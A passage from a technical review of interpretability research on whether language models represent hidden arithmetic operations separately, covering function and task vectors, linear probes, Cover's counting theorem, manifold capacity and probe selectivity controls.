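The causal evidence is stronger in small transformers that Han and colleagues trained from scratch on a task with a known hidden variable. Each example paired a list of 16 random numbers with a weighted sum of four of them. There were four non-overlapping sets of four positions, and the prompt didn't indicate which set was in use. A network needs about four examples if it can infer the set, but about 16 if it can't, because it then has to estimate a weight for every position.

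Early in training, the hidden states for all four sets were mixed, and the network's errors resembled those of a 16-position method. Then the states for one set split off, and the error on that set dropped. Once the states for all four sets had separated, the network performed about as well as the best four-position method. In one of three repeat runs, the error fell together for all four sets instead of dropping early for one.

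The researchers then replaced the layer 5 state with the average state for another set. Early in training, only one set had split off from the other three. Swapping among those three had little effect, but swapping between the two clusters sharply increased the error. At the end of training, every swap to a different set sharply increased the error. So these networks used one distinct procedure for each cluster.

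Tasks seem less likely to separate when they have more in common. With eight sets in two groups, where positions overlapped within each group, the network separated the groups but never the sets within them. Results for different families of equations are unclear. The main text reports that linear, sparse linear and bent-line regression overlapped heavily, probably because one procedure could handle all three. An appendix refers to the same figure but reports clear separation for a different list of families.

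For arithmetic, this suggests that addition and subtraction might separate less clearly than addition and multiplication do. Subtracting 5 is the same as adding −5, so a network could use largely the same procedure for both.

### Function vectors and task vectors

Two methods from 2023 showed that a single vector can make a model perform a task without any examples. Todd and colleagues introduced one of them in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023). It works on attention heads, the separate units inside an attention block that each bring in information from earlier tokens. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, describe the procedure in detail:

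1. Run the model on prompts with examples of one task, such as addition with "#", and keep those it answers correctly. Save the output of every attention head at the last token, and average each head's output over about 100 prompts.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer shows which task to do.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises. Repeat this for every head.
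4. Choose the heads with the largest effects across many tasks, usually 20 in a model of this size. The function vector for addition is the sum of their average outputs on addition prompts.
5. Give the model a new problem without examples and add the vector to the hidden state at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers.

In symbols, head j in layer l has the effect

CIE = P(correct answer | output of the head set to ā_lj) − P(correct answer)

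where ā_lj is the head's average output on intact prompts, and the function vector is v = Σ ā_lj over the chosen heads. If the method works for addition, adding v to "9 # 4 =" should make the model answer 13.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) used a simpler procedure in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. They ran the model on examples followed by a dummy query and saved the hidden state at the last token in a middle layer. They then ran the model on a real query without examples and replaced the hidden state at the same place with the saved one. Their task vector is therefore the whole hidden state, while a function vector contains only the output of heads that the researcher selected for their effect.

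Later work complicates the idea that a single compact vector represents the task. Wang (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, found that a function vector is roughly a sum of contributions from the individual examples. When some examples were ambiguous, the model gave more weight to the clearer ones, so 7 # 5 = 12 should count for more than 2 # 2 = 4, which could be addition or multiplication. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) distinguishes heads that keep the hidden state in the region for the task from heads that turn it towards the correct answer. A vector summed over both kinds of head would therefore mix information about the task with information about the answer.

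*Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces* (Hu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3-8B on adding a hidden number and traced this ability to just three attention heads. All the tasks were additions, so they varied the number to add but not the operation.

A hidden arithmetic step can also appear well after the network's middle layers. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave models false sums such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, followed by 3 + 3 =. All six models they tested could follow the pattern and add one to the true sum, answering 7. Gemma-2 9B was 86% accurate with 16 examples. When the researchers replaced the outputs of six of its attention heads with those from a prompt of ordinary sums, the model always gave the ordinary sum. Replacing six random heads changed little.

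The "+1" function was spread across several heads. For an input x, one head raised the score of x + 1, another lowered the score of x − 1, and another raised the scores of all digits above x. The summed outputs of nine heads came close to "+1". In Llama-2 7B, the corresponding heads were in layers 29 to 31, while Todd and colleagues had found their function vector heads before layer 20. A probe at a middle layer might therefore detect the visible addition but miss the hidden "+1" step.

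### The same task in different formats

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found that the function vector for a task differs with the format of the examples. If each operation had one region, the vector should be much the same in every format. They tested seven relations between words, such as antonym, synonym and singular to plural, each in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple choice in English. The models were Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion).

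Function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, meaning that they pointed in almost unrelated directions. Within a format type, vectors were nearly identical whatever the relation, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90 in the largest Llama model. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for orthogonal ones.)

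The researchers then looked for heads that represent the relation itself. For each head, they compared its outputs on all pairs of prompts and checked whether the outputs were more similar when the two prompts had the same relation, whatever their format. They call the summed output of the best heads a concept vector. These heads were in similar layers to the function vector heads, but were mostly different heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, the top five heads of each type had none in common, and the top 20 had one.

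The steering test used prompts that mixed two relations. After examples of antonyms and then of French translations, the 70-billion-parameter model gave the French word for "salty" a probability of 49%, and "sweet" 2%. Adding an antonym function vector from open-ended English examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The function vector from multiple-choice examples instead raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, because it encoded the multiple-choice answer format. The concept vector from multiple-choice examples still raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 points. In general, concept vectors had smaller effects but carried over better between formats.

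Function vectors for the same operation in different formats can be nearly orthogonal and still share a direction for that operation. Suppose each vector is the sum of a format part of length 3 and an operation part of length 1, with all the parts at right angles to each other. Two operations in the same format then have a cosine similarity of 9/10 = 0.9, while the same operation in two formats has a cosine similarity of only 1/10 = 0.1. These figures are much like those Opiełka and colleagues report, yet the same flat boundary would separate the two operations equally well in both formats. Subtracting each format's average vector before comparing operations would show whether the vectors have such a shared part.

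So the result rules out a single tight cluster of function vectors for each relation, but not linear separation. Concept vectors suggest that some of the information is common to all formats. The study had no arithmetic tasks, so it remains open whether the same holds for arithmetic.

### Examples and instructions

A prompt can also state the task as an instruction, such as "Add the two numbers". Davidson and colleagues adapted the function vector procedure to short instructions and compared the resulting vectors with those from examples, using about 50 simple tasks. Of the 20 most important attention heads for each type of prompt, only 7 were the same in Llama-3.2-3B and only 4 in Llama-3.1-8B. The base and instruction-tuned versions of each model had the same count.

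Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one, as would be expected if they contained different information. But for some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit came from the stronger intervention. The researchers conclude that examples and instructions lead to different, partly overlapping task representations. They acknowledge that a common representation could exist that their method doesn't find.

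Tuning had a much larger effect on vectors from instructions than on vectors from examples. Instruction vectors worked better in tuned models, and in the OLMo-2 7B family they improved after both supervised tuning and preference tuning. Examples are therefore the fairer test of a claim about pretraining alone. A base model that doesn't respond well to "Add the two numbers" may still distinguish addition from multiplication when it sees examples.

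In *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026), a linear probe identified the task behind an instruction with more than 98% accuracy, and the tasks were separated in both base and tuned models. But different tasks have differently worded instructions, so the probe could be detecting the wording instead of the task, just as a probe on "7 + 5 =" could be detecting the plus sign instead of addition.

Given these findings, "one region per operation" is too simple a prediction. Addition could have one region for worked examples, another for instructions and a third for word problems, and all three could still lie on the same side of a flat boundary. Researchers can also use the transfer test for different wordings to check this, by training a probe on prompts that hide the operator and testing it on prompts that name the operation, then swapping the two sets.

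### Familiar tasks and new ones

The separation might also depend on whether the model has met the task before. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, studied this in small transformers with sequences from biased dice, linear regression and Markov chains, in which each token depends on the one before. They define a task vector as the average hidden state for one task minus the average over all tasks, after a long context. With three tasks, a hidden state is approximately

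h ≈ m + β₁θ₁ + β₂θ₂ + β₃θ₃ + ν

where m is the overall average, the θs are the task vectors, and ν depends on the current token. The weights β are never negative and add up to 1. They closely followed the probability of each task given the sequence so far, as Bayes' rule would compute it. If the same held for hidden arithmetic, the single example 2 # 2 = 4 would put the state halfway between addition and multiplication, and a second example such as 7 # 5 = 12 would move it to addition. States after only a few examples could then lie between the clusters because the evidence is ambiguous, even in a model that separates the operations perfectly.

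When training included enough different tasks, the networks could also handle sequences from tasks they had never seen, but the hidden states for these sequences were nearly orthogonal to the space spanned by the main task vectors. The researchers measured the damage from removing each space as a share of the benefit the network got from context, so at 100% the network does no better than it would without context. In the dice experiment, removing the task-vector space caused damage of 211% on familiar tasks and 12% on new ones. Removing a small space orthogonal to it caused damage of 96% on new tasks and 4% on familiar ones.

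The evidence from pretrained models is weaker. Yan and colleagues took 12 word tasks from Todd and colleagues, such as antonyms and English to French, and made new tasks by changing the input word or the answer in an unnatural way. They tested 12 models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. As examples accumulated, hidden states for the familiar tasks moved towards their own task vectors, while those for the altered tasks stayed nearly orthogonal to the task-vector space. Gemma-3-4B was an exception.

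This doesn't yet show that novelty made the difference. Three task vectors span only a plane in a space of thousands of dimensions, and almost anything unrelated to them will be nearly orthogonal to that plane. A familiar task that wasn't used to define the plane might also be nearly orthogonal to it. The researchers make a similar point about their small networks, where they compared the result with random spaces and intervened on the hidden states, but they did not intervene on the pretrained models.

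Lee and Vijayan looked for a space in which a task becomes simple vector arithmetic. They tested six models, five of them base models, on six word tasks. For each task, they found the 30 directions along which the hidden states varied most, and tried to predict the answer token's position along each direction from the positions of the query and the separator before the answer. Averaged over the three best fits, the predictions explained 65 to 99% of the variance, compared with 1 or 2% when they shuffled the answers.

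Shuffling doesn't rule out the possibility that the directions track position in the text. A query and its answer are close together in the prompt, so such a direction could fit well whatever the task, and shuffling would destroy that fit too. Changing the hidden state along the three best directions changed the answer in 96 to 100% of trials in three base models, compared with 1 to 25% for the three worst directions. The best directions therefore affect the output, but the changed answer may not be the answer to a different task. The study also analysed each task separately and included no new tasks, so it can't show whether familiar and new tasks occupy different spaces.

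Addition, subtraction and multiplication are familiar to any large pretrained model, even if "#" is an unusual symbol for them. The false sums that Ye and colleagues used could be used to test whether this familiarity matters. A researcher could use "#" for ordinary addition in some prompts and for addition plus one in others, with the same operands throughout. The answers would differ by only 1, so their size would do little to distinguish the two operations. The researcher could also leave a third, familiar operation out of the task-vector space to measure how far from that space a familiar task can lie.

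## Measuring how well the operations separate

After collecting hidden states from a balanced set of problems, a researcher can test whether flat boundaries separate addition, subtraction and multiplication without error. The result means little when there are fewer problems than hidden-state dimensions. A counting theorem gives the number of problems at which it becomes meaningful.

### When any labels are separable

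Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted the ways in which a flat boundary can divide a set of points. With two classes, N points have 2^N possible labellings. Suppose the points are in general position in d dimensions, meaning that any d of them are linearly independent. The number of labellings that a hyperplane through the origin can separate is then

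C(N, d) = 2 × Σ (N−1 choose k), summed from k = 0 to d−1

The theorem now carries Cover's name, though he credited several earlier proofs. His own proof adds one point at a time. A separable labelling of the first N points always extends to a new point in at least one way, because the point falls on one side of the boundary or the other. It extends in both ways if a separating hyperplane can pass exactly through the new point, since a slight tilt then puts the point on either side. Hyperplanes through that point have one dimension fewer in which to vary, so this holds for C(N, d−1) labellings, and

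C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1)

Dividing the count by 2^N gives the chance that a random labelling is separable, which equals the chance of getting at most d−1 heads in N−1 tosses of a fair coin. This chance is 1 when N is no larger than d and exactly one half at N = 2d, and it drops steeply around that point. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, and a boundary that need not pass through the origin adds one, so d is 4,097. Such a boundary can fit about 98.5% of random labellings for 8,000 points, half for 8,194 and about 1% for 8,400.

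Most probing studies are far below this limit. Sahoo and colleagues, for example, had 750 questions and a model with hidden states of 5,120 numbers. If the states are in general position, a linear probe can fit the three reasoning types perfectly, but it can fit any other labels just as well. Having three classes makes no difference, because a hyperplane can separate each class from the other two. (General position can fail if hidden states are identical, as they are for question marks at the embedding layer.)

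Cover's work also helps explain why a probe should be scored only on held-out problems. He called a new point ambiguous if two boundaries that both fit the training points would classify it differently. If there are no more training points than dimensions, every new point is ambiguous. Even with four times as many training points as dimensions, by his formula about a third of new points are ambiguous when the training labels are random. So fitting the training points doesn't determine a probe's answers on new problems, and the probe will do consistently better than chance on those problems only if the labels follow some pattern in the hidden states. The test set also has to be large enough, because with 150 held-out problems in three equal classes, a probe that guesses will score between about 26% and 41% in 95% of runs.

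### Classes that no flat boundary divides

If a linear probe does no better than chance on held-out problems, the hidden states may still distinguish the classes. The standard example is XOR, which has four points at the corners of a square, with (0, 0) and (1, 1) in one class and (0, 1) and (1, 0) in the other. No line separates the classes, because if two points are on the same side of a line, so is their midpoint, and both classes have their midpoint at (½, ½). Cover's formula gives the same result. Lines in the plane that need not pass through the origin count as d = 3, so they can separate 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings of four points, all except XOR and the same labelling with the classes swapped.

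A two-layer probe can separate the classes in an XOR arrangement. For a point (x, y), its first layer can compute a = max(0, x + y) and b = max(0, x + y − 1). Then a − 2b is 0 for (0, 0) and (1, 1), and 1 for the other two corners. A nearest-neighbour rule also works if each corner is a tight cloud of points, because each point's nearest neighbours come from its own corner. Han and colleagues' score for hidden operators uses such a rule, so it could detect this arrangement. A line can classify three of the four corners correctly, but the best logistic regression fit on four equal clouds sets all weights to zero and gives 50% accuracy.

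For arithmetic, an XOR arrangement would require a special coincidence. Suppose addition shifts the hidden state in one direction when the problem is written in symbols and in exactly the opposite direction when it is a word problem, while subtraction does the reverse. In this XOR arrangement, the two additions average to the same point as the two subtractions, so the shared operation shift o_k in the earlier decomposition is zero and only the format-specific part c_fk remains.

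But if the two shifts are merely unrelated, they don't cancel, and a single hyperplane can separate the operations in both formats. So a linear probe trained on symbols and word problems together could reach 100% accuracy even if the model represented addition in two unrelated ways. This is another reason to leave one format out of the training set.

Researchers who suspect a curved boundary can train a non-linear probe, but such a probe can fit far more labellings than a linear one. Cover showed that his count also applies to curved boundaries whose equations are linear in their coefficients. A quadratic boundary in 4,096 dimensions has 8,394,753 coefficients, so it can fit any labelling of that many points in general position. Any advantage over a linear probe therefore needs its own controls.

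### Manifold capacity

A researcher who has too few points for the number of dimensions can collect more points or reduce the dimensions. Manifold capacity is based on reducing the dimensions, and measures how few are enough to keep the classes apart.

Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Prompting*, define it through random projections. Project all hidden states onto D random directions, pick one class, and check whether a hyperplane through the origin still separates it from the rest. With few directions this nearly always fails, and with many it nearly always succeeds. The critical dimension D\* is roughly where it succeeds half the time. For P classes, the capacity is

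α = P / D\*

so three operations that need six dimensions have a capacity of 0.5. Cover's theorem gives a useful reference value. If every class is a single point and the points get random labels, half of the labellings are separable in P/2 dimensions, and the capacity is 2. Broad clouds usually need more dimensions and have lower capacities.

For two classes, Chun and colleagues compute the critical dimension without carrying out the projections. They give each hidden state x_i a sign y_i, +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and form the signed points y_i x_i. All sums of signed points with non-negative weights make up a cone, V. The formula is

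N\* = ⟨ ‖Π_V(t)‖² ⟩, with t drawn from N(0, I)

Here t is a random vector with independent standard normal coordinates, Π_V(t) is the point of the cone closest to t, and the angle brackets stand for the average over many such vectors. The capacity is 2/N\*.

N\* measures how wide the cone is. A boundary separates the classes if its perpendicular vector is at less than 90° to every signed point. The wider the cone, the smaller the range of vectors that meet this condition. If the cone is narrow, even a random subspace with few dimensions is likely to contain one.

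Two separable cases show how much capacity can vary. In the first, all signed points lie on a single ray, as they would if each class were a tight cluster and the clusters were on opposite sides of the origin. The projection of t onto that ray has length z when z is positive and zero otherwise, where z is standard normal. The average of z² is 1, and positive values contribute half of that, so N\* = 0.5 and the capacity is 4. In the second case, 256 signed points are all at right angles to one another. The projection now keeps the positive part of each of 256 independent coordinates. Each coordinate contributes 0.5, so N\* = 128 and the capacity is 2/128, or about 0.016. This matches Cover's theorem, by which half of all labellings of 256 points are separable in 128 dimensions.

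| Signed points | N\* | Capacity | Separable by a hyperplane? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on one ray | 0.5 | 4 | Yes |
| 256 at right angles | 128 | 0.016 | Yes |
| The four XOR corners, centred on the origin | 2 | 1 | No |

The last row shows that a high capacity does not guarantee that points are separable. The signed XOR points surround the origin, so their cone fills the whole plane and the formula returns 2. These points cannot be separated in any number of dimensions, yet their capacity is 64 times that of the separable points in the row above.

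### Why capacity needs shuffled labels

The capacity that means "no separation" depends mainly on the number of points. With random labels and points in general position, it is about 2/m for classes of m points each. A capacity of 0.04 is therefore the chance value with 50 problems per operation, but ten times the chance value with 500. The simplest way to correct for this is to shuffle the labels among the same hidden states and recompute the capacity. Only the excess over the shuffled value is evidence that the hidden states are organized by operation.

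Chun and colleagues point out that their formula has no regularization to choose and no split between training and test data, so it avoids errors that come from how a researcher trains a probe. Chance can still affect the result, because the formula describes one particular sample of points, and any labelling of 256 points in 4,096 dimensions is separable to some degree. Wording can also affect it, since the plus sign alone could make the capacity high and leave the shuffled value low.

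Comparing each operation with the other two can also understate how well they separate. Suppose subtraction, addition and multiplication lie in that order along a line, like the earlier values −10, 0 and 23. A linear probe with three outputs can tell them apart, but the comparison for addition fails because no single cut-off separates it from the other two. Measuring capacity for each pair of operations avoids this problem.

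Capacity also depends on where the origin is, because the boundaries in these formulas must pass through it. Two tight clusters that lie close together but far from the origin have an N\* of nearly 1.5 and a capacity of about 1.3. Subtracting their common average puts them on opposite sides of the origin and raises the capacity to 4, without moving them relative to each other. Researchers can compare capacities only if they have centred the hidden states in the same way.

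### The best boundary and a random one

A probe and a capacity can also disagree because they measure different things. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, illustrate this with two oval clouds in a plane. The clouds are centred at μ and −μ on the first axis, with a spread of σ₁ along that axis and σ₂ along the second. The best boundary is the second axis itself, and its accuracy depends only on μ and σ₁. If a researcher instead projects the points onto a line at angle θ to the first axis, the best possible accuracy is

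accuracy(θ) = Φ( μ|cos θ| / √(σ₁² cos²θ + σ₂² sin²θ) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take μ = 2 and σ₁ = 1. The best boundary is always right 97.7% of the time. On a line at 45°, accuracy is also 97.7% if σ₂ is 0.1, but it falls to 92.1% if σ₂ is 1 and to 57.9% if σ₂ is 10. The critical dimension rises along with σ₂, so capacity falls while the best linear probe does equally well throughout.

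The choice of numbers in the arithmetic problems therefore affects capacity. If hidden states vary with the size of the operands, drawing operands from 1 to 1,000 instead of 1 to 10 could lower the capacity for operations without weakening the direction that distinguishes them. Capacity can be compared between two models, or two layers, only when it is measured on the same problems.

Chou and colleagues break capacity down into four geometric properties. Capacity falls when clouds are larger, when they extend in more dimensions, when the centres of different clouds point in similar directions, and when the clouds vary along similar directions. They argue that a low critical dimension is useful because a network's next stage does not start with the best boundary and must find a workable one. In small networks learning to add modulo 113, they found that the hidden representation improved gradually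 during the long period before test accuracy suddenly rose. The classes were the 113 possible sums, so the result concerns answers rather than operations, but it shows that a network's output can be a poor guide to how well its hidden states separate.

### Word classes in early transformers

The first application to transformer language models concerned grammar. Mamou, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations*, measured capacity in BERT, three of its relatives (RoBERTa, ALBERT and DistilBERT) and the original GPT. The BERT models learn to fill in blanked-out words from the text on both sides, while GPT predicts the next word. The researchers sorted hidden states by five kinds of label:

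- the word itself (80 frequent words)
- part of speech (33 tags)
- type of meaning (61 tags)
- named entities such as people and places
- depth in the sentence's grammatical tree (22 levels)

They sampled 50 occurrences per label where the text had that many.

How capacity changed across layers depended on whether the word was visible. When the word was blanked out and the hidden state was taken at the blank, capacity rose from layer to layer for every kind of label except tree depth. Early hidden states at a blank contain little except its position, and the network gradually builds up a prediction of the missing word. When the word was visible, capacity for words was highest at the start and then fell steeply, as context made the hidden states for different occurrences of the same word less alike. Capacity for parts of speech also fell, but less.

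That fall closely parallels the plus-sign problem. Many English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so the word itself can separate the classes before the network processes any context. To remove this cue, the researchers used 25 words, such as "back" and "close", that occur as at least three parts of speech. For these words, capacity for parts of speech rose across the layers, most clearly in the middle ones. Similarly, visible arithmetic signs might be most separated in early layers because of the symbols themselves, while hidden operators would separate only later. Measuring capacity at a single layer would not distinguish these two cases.

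Mamou and colleagues also found that the amount of training data can reverse a probe's trend across layers. With the words visible, linear classifiers trained on 80% of the data became more accurate in later layers, as earlier work had reported, but those trained on only 10% became less accurate. They suggest that later layers mix up the word classes overall but separate the different uses of each word, and that a probe with plenty of data can use this second effect. A study of operations should therefore vary the number of training problems before concluding where the operations separate best.

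Training BERT to tag parts of speech raised its capacity for visible words from 0.09 after the first update to 0.24 after the fiftieth, while the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.04 to 0.87. With 50 examples per class, the chance value is 2/50 = 0.04, so capacity went from about twice that value to about six times. By the end, capacity increased across the layers instead of falling. Tuning had little effect on capacity for blanked-out words. Because 50 updates can change capacity this much, finding well-separated operations in an instruction-tuned model is weak evidence that its base model separates them too.

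For comparison, they shuffled the labels and, separately, gave BERT random weights. With shuffled labels, capacity closely matched the chance value. With random weights it did not always match, although the paper's main text suggests that it did. When words were visible, the random network's capacity started above the chance value, because even random weights give different words different vectors, but below the trained model's capacity. A result on operations therefore needs both shuffled labels and an untrained network as baselines.

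### Prompting and separation in base models

Kirsanov and colleagues applied the method to two modern base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. They used another language model to write 1,000 sentences, each with one of five sentiments, one of five topics and one of five intents, such as sarcasm or humour. They asked the base models to classify the 500 test sentences. Some prompts contained an instruction listing the categories, and others contained 1 to 40 worked examples. In the main experiments, each class manifold corresponded to one sentiment.

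When the researchers averaged the hidden states over the words of the sentence, examples raised capacity in early and middle layers, but an instruction barely changed it there. At the last token, an instruction raised capacity from about layer 8 of Llama's 32 layers onward, and examples raised it further.

Higher capacity didn't always mean better answers. With five examples or fewer, the models answered less accurately than with an instruction, although the sentiments were better separated at the last token. Accuracy with five examples ranged from below 10% to about 60%, depending on which examples were in the prompt, but capacity at the final layer hardly changed. The researchers conclude that the hidden states held well-organized categories, but the final step, which turns a hidden state into scores for words, didn't turn them into correct answers. Any output other than the correct label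 counted as wrong, even if it wasn't a category name, so some of the failures may come from models that hadn't picked up the expected form of answer.

They found a similar dissociation when they consistently swapped the labels in the examples, for instance by writing "Anger" after joyful sentences. Accuracy was low, but capacity was about the same as with the normal labels. When they replaced the labels with arbitrary letters, capacity at the last token was much lower. Separation at that token therefore seems to depend partly on the words the model is preparing to write. Separation at an equals sign could similarly depend on the answer instead of the operation.

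They also tested soft prompts, short sequences of vectors trained directly while the model stays fixed. Soft prompts gave better accuracy than worked examples but lower capacity at the last token, and left the early and middle layers almost unchanged. So even within one base model, methods that lead to similar answers can produce quite different geometry.

Topic examples also raised the capacity for sentiment in the middle layers, possibly because the model had seen more sentences of the same kind. Near the end of the network, however, more topic examples lowered the capacity for sentiment. A measurement at the last layer could therefore miss distinctions that the model had made in earlier layers and no longer needed.

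These are base models, as the claim about pretraining requires, but the classes were properties of the sentences, and the task stayed the same within each comparison. An equivalent arithmetic test would group the states by the task that the examples define, which for "9 # 4 =" is the hidden operation. The finding on accuracy still matters for such a test, because a base model that answers "9 # 4 =" wrongly may still have hidden states that distinguish addition from multiplication. A study that keeps only correctly answered problems could therefore misjudge the separation. Reporting results for both correctly and incorrectly answered problems would show whether it does.

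### Separation that comes and goes

Chun and colleagues found with their logic problems that separation also changes from one token to the next when a model reasons in written steps. They gave their main model, Ministral 3 8B Reasoning, 256 nested expressions like "((True and False) or (True xor True))", but five levels deep and with 31 operations each. Half of the expressions were true and half were false. The model got 254 right when it wrote out its steps, but only 59% right when it had to answer immediately.

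The prompt fixed the order and format of the steps. For each operation, the model wrote a header, a line with the logic and a line with the result. The researchers could therefore compare all 256 problems at the same point in the same step, such as the colon just before the model wrote "True" or "False". At each point, they grouped the hidden states by the correct result of one operation and computed the capacity. With 256 hidden states in two classes, chance gives a capacity of about 0.016.

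At layer 20, the capacity for a result peaked, fell close to chance, and rose again, less strongly, when the model needed that result for an operation higher up. Linear probes were still more than 90% accurate while the model processed the next two operations. The rise began in layers 13 to 15 and spread to the other layers.

Part of the first peak could come from the model preparing to write "True" or "False". At the colon before the result, the same direction separated the two classes for every operation, and the researchers take this to be the direction for those two words. The second peak is harder to explain that way. When the researchers had the model write 15 asterisks in place of the whole logic line, so that it didn't repeat the earlier results, the capacity for those results still rose when the model needed them. The directions for the left and right inputs were also much the same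 across the whole tree, as we would expect if the model applied one procedure at every step.

The pattern held beyond this setup, though the other models were less accurate.

| Task | Model | Correct final answers out of 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Logic trees | Ministral 3 8B Reasoning | 254 |
| Logic trees | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 248 |
| Logic trees | gpt-oss-20b | 200 |
| Eligibility, fixed format | Ministral 3 8B Reasoning | 256 |
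| Eligibility, free wording | Ministral 3 8B Reasoning | 213 |
| Eligibility, free wording | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 166 |

In the eligibility task, the model read a paragraph about an applicant, compared facts such as age and income with thresholds, and combined the results with "and" and "or". Capacity rose and fell in the same way in all six rows.

Chun and colleagues interpret high probe accuracy as a sign that the model retains information, and high capacity as a sign that the information is ready for use. They think the model makes a result easy to separate when it is used, then rotates it away to leave room for the next computation. The oval clouds in Chou and colleagues' example suggest a simpler possibility. If the next operation makes the hidden states vary more, the capacity for the previous result will fall even if that result's direction hasn't changed. Chun and colleagues did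 find that the directions for solving an operation and for recalling its result were mostly at right angles, which supports some kind of rotation. They also found that the hidden states varied in only about 10 dimensions throughout, but this doesn't show how far they spread along each one. Comparing the distance between the two class averages with the spread around them at each step would help distinguish the two explanations.

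The study can't show that models separate operations, because the classes were truth values. "True and True" and "False or True" have different operators, but both are true, so they belong to the same class. All the models had also been trained further after pretraining. A more relevant test would use the same kind of expression in a base model and group hidden states by whether a step calls for "and", "or" or "xor". Because the operators are visible in the text, this test would again need problems that hide them. It would also need to cover several tokens and layers. If operations separate as briefly as truth values do, a low capacity at one position could just mean that the researcher looked too early or too late.

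## Ruling out a probe that works out the operation itself

A linear probe can identify the operation from a hidden state that stores only the operands a and b and the answer c, as the earlier calculation with 7 and 5 showed. Its reliability depends on the operands.

Under addition, c − a equals b, and under subtraction it equals −b. As long as b is positive, a flat boundary at c − a = 0 puts every addition on one side and every subtraction on the other. Multiplication needs one more term. The quantity c − a − b is zero for every addition, and for a multiplication it is

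ab − a − b = (a − 1)(b − 1) − 1

If both operands are at least 2, this is zero for 2 × 2 and at least 1 for every other pair.

| Problem | a | b | c | c − a | c − a − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 5 | 7 | 5 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 7 − 5 | 7 | 5 | 2 | −5 | −10 |
| 7 × 5 | 7 | 5 | 35 | 28 | 23 |
| 2 × 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 × 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

With cut-offs at −1 and ½, the probe correctly classifies 191 of the 192 problems with operands from 2 to 9 (99.5%), missing only 2 × 2.

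Real hidden states don't store numbers this cleanly, but the trick also works with rough values. Suppose a probe recovers a and c with independent random errors, each with a standard deviation of 20. The sign of c − a still distinguishes addition from subtraction 96% of the time when b is 50, but only 57% of the time when b is 5. A probe that works this way should therefore make most of its mistakes when b is small. There is no reason to expect that pattern if the model has a separate marker for the operation, so plotting accuracy against b is an easy first check.

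### Control tasks and selectivity

The best-known check on probes addresses memorization, another way a probe can succeed without the model's help. Hewitt and Liang studied ELMo, a 2018 network that gives each word a vector depending on its sentence. Their real task was to identify a word's part of speech from 45 tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and kept it the same everywhere, so if "dog" drew "adverb", it counted as an adverb in every sentence. A probe can learn such labels only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

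| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |

The largest probe learned arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones, so its 0.1-point advantage over the linear probe is weak evidence about ELMo. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely reduced its accuracy and more than tripled its selectivity. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, was the usual way to restrain a probe, but it didn't help here. Selectivity with dropout was 4.1.

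Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on word identity.

### Selectivity in current models

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) applied the same test to 25 models, from BERT Base to Llama 3.1 8B, and to six languages. They probed for a word's dictionary form, or lexeme ("walk" for "walked"), and for its inflection, such as past tense or plural. At each layer they trained a linear probe and a non-linear one with 64 hidden units. For the control task, they gave each word form a random label.

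In English, linear probes identified inflection with about 0.9 accuracy or higher at every layer, and selectivity was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 after the earliest layers. For lexemes, accuracy started high and fell with depth, and selectivity stayed low.

The researchers compared the two kinds of probe by subtracting the linear probe's selectivity from the non-linear probe's. The table shows this difference for inflection in five base models, halfway through the network. Each control accuracy is the reported accuracy minus the reported selectivity.

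| Base model | Linear, real / control | Non-linear, real / control | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 97.4 / 49.2 | 97.7 / 56.3 | −6.8 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 95.9 / 42.1 | 97.0 / 50.0 | −6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.6 / 42.8 | 96.3 / 50.7 | −8.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 97.4 / 55.8 | 97.1 / 56.7 | −1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 95.9 / 37.0 | 95.6 / 30.9 | +5.8 |

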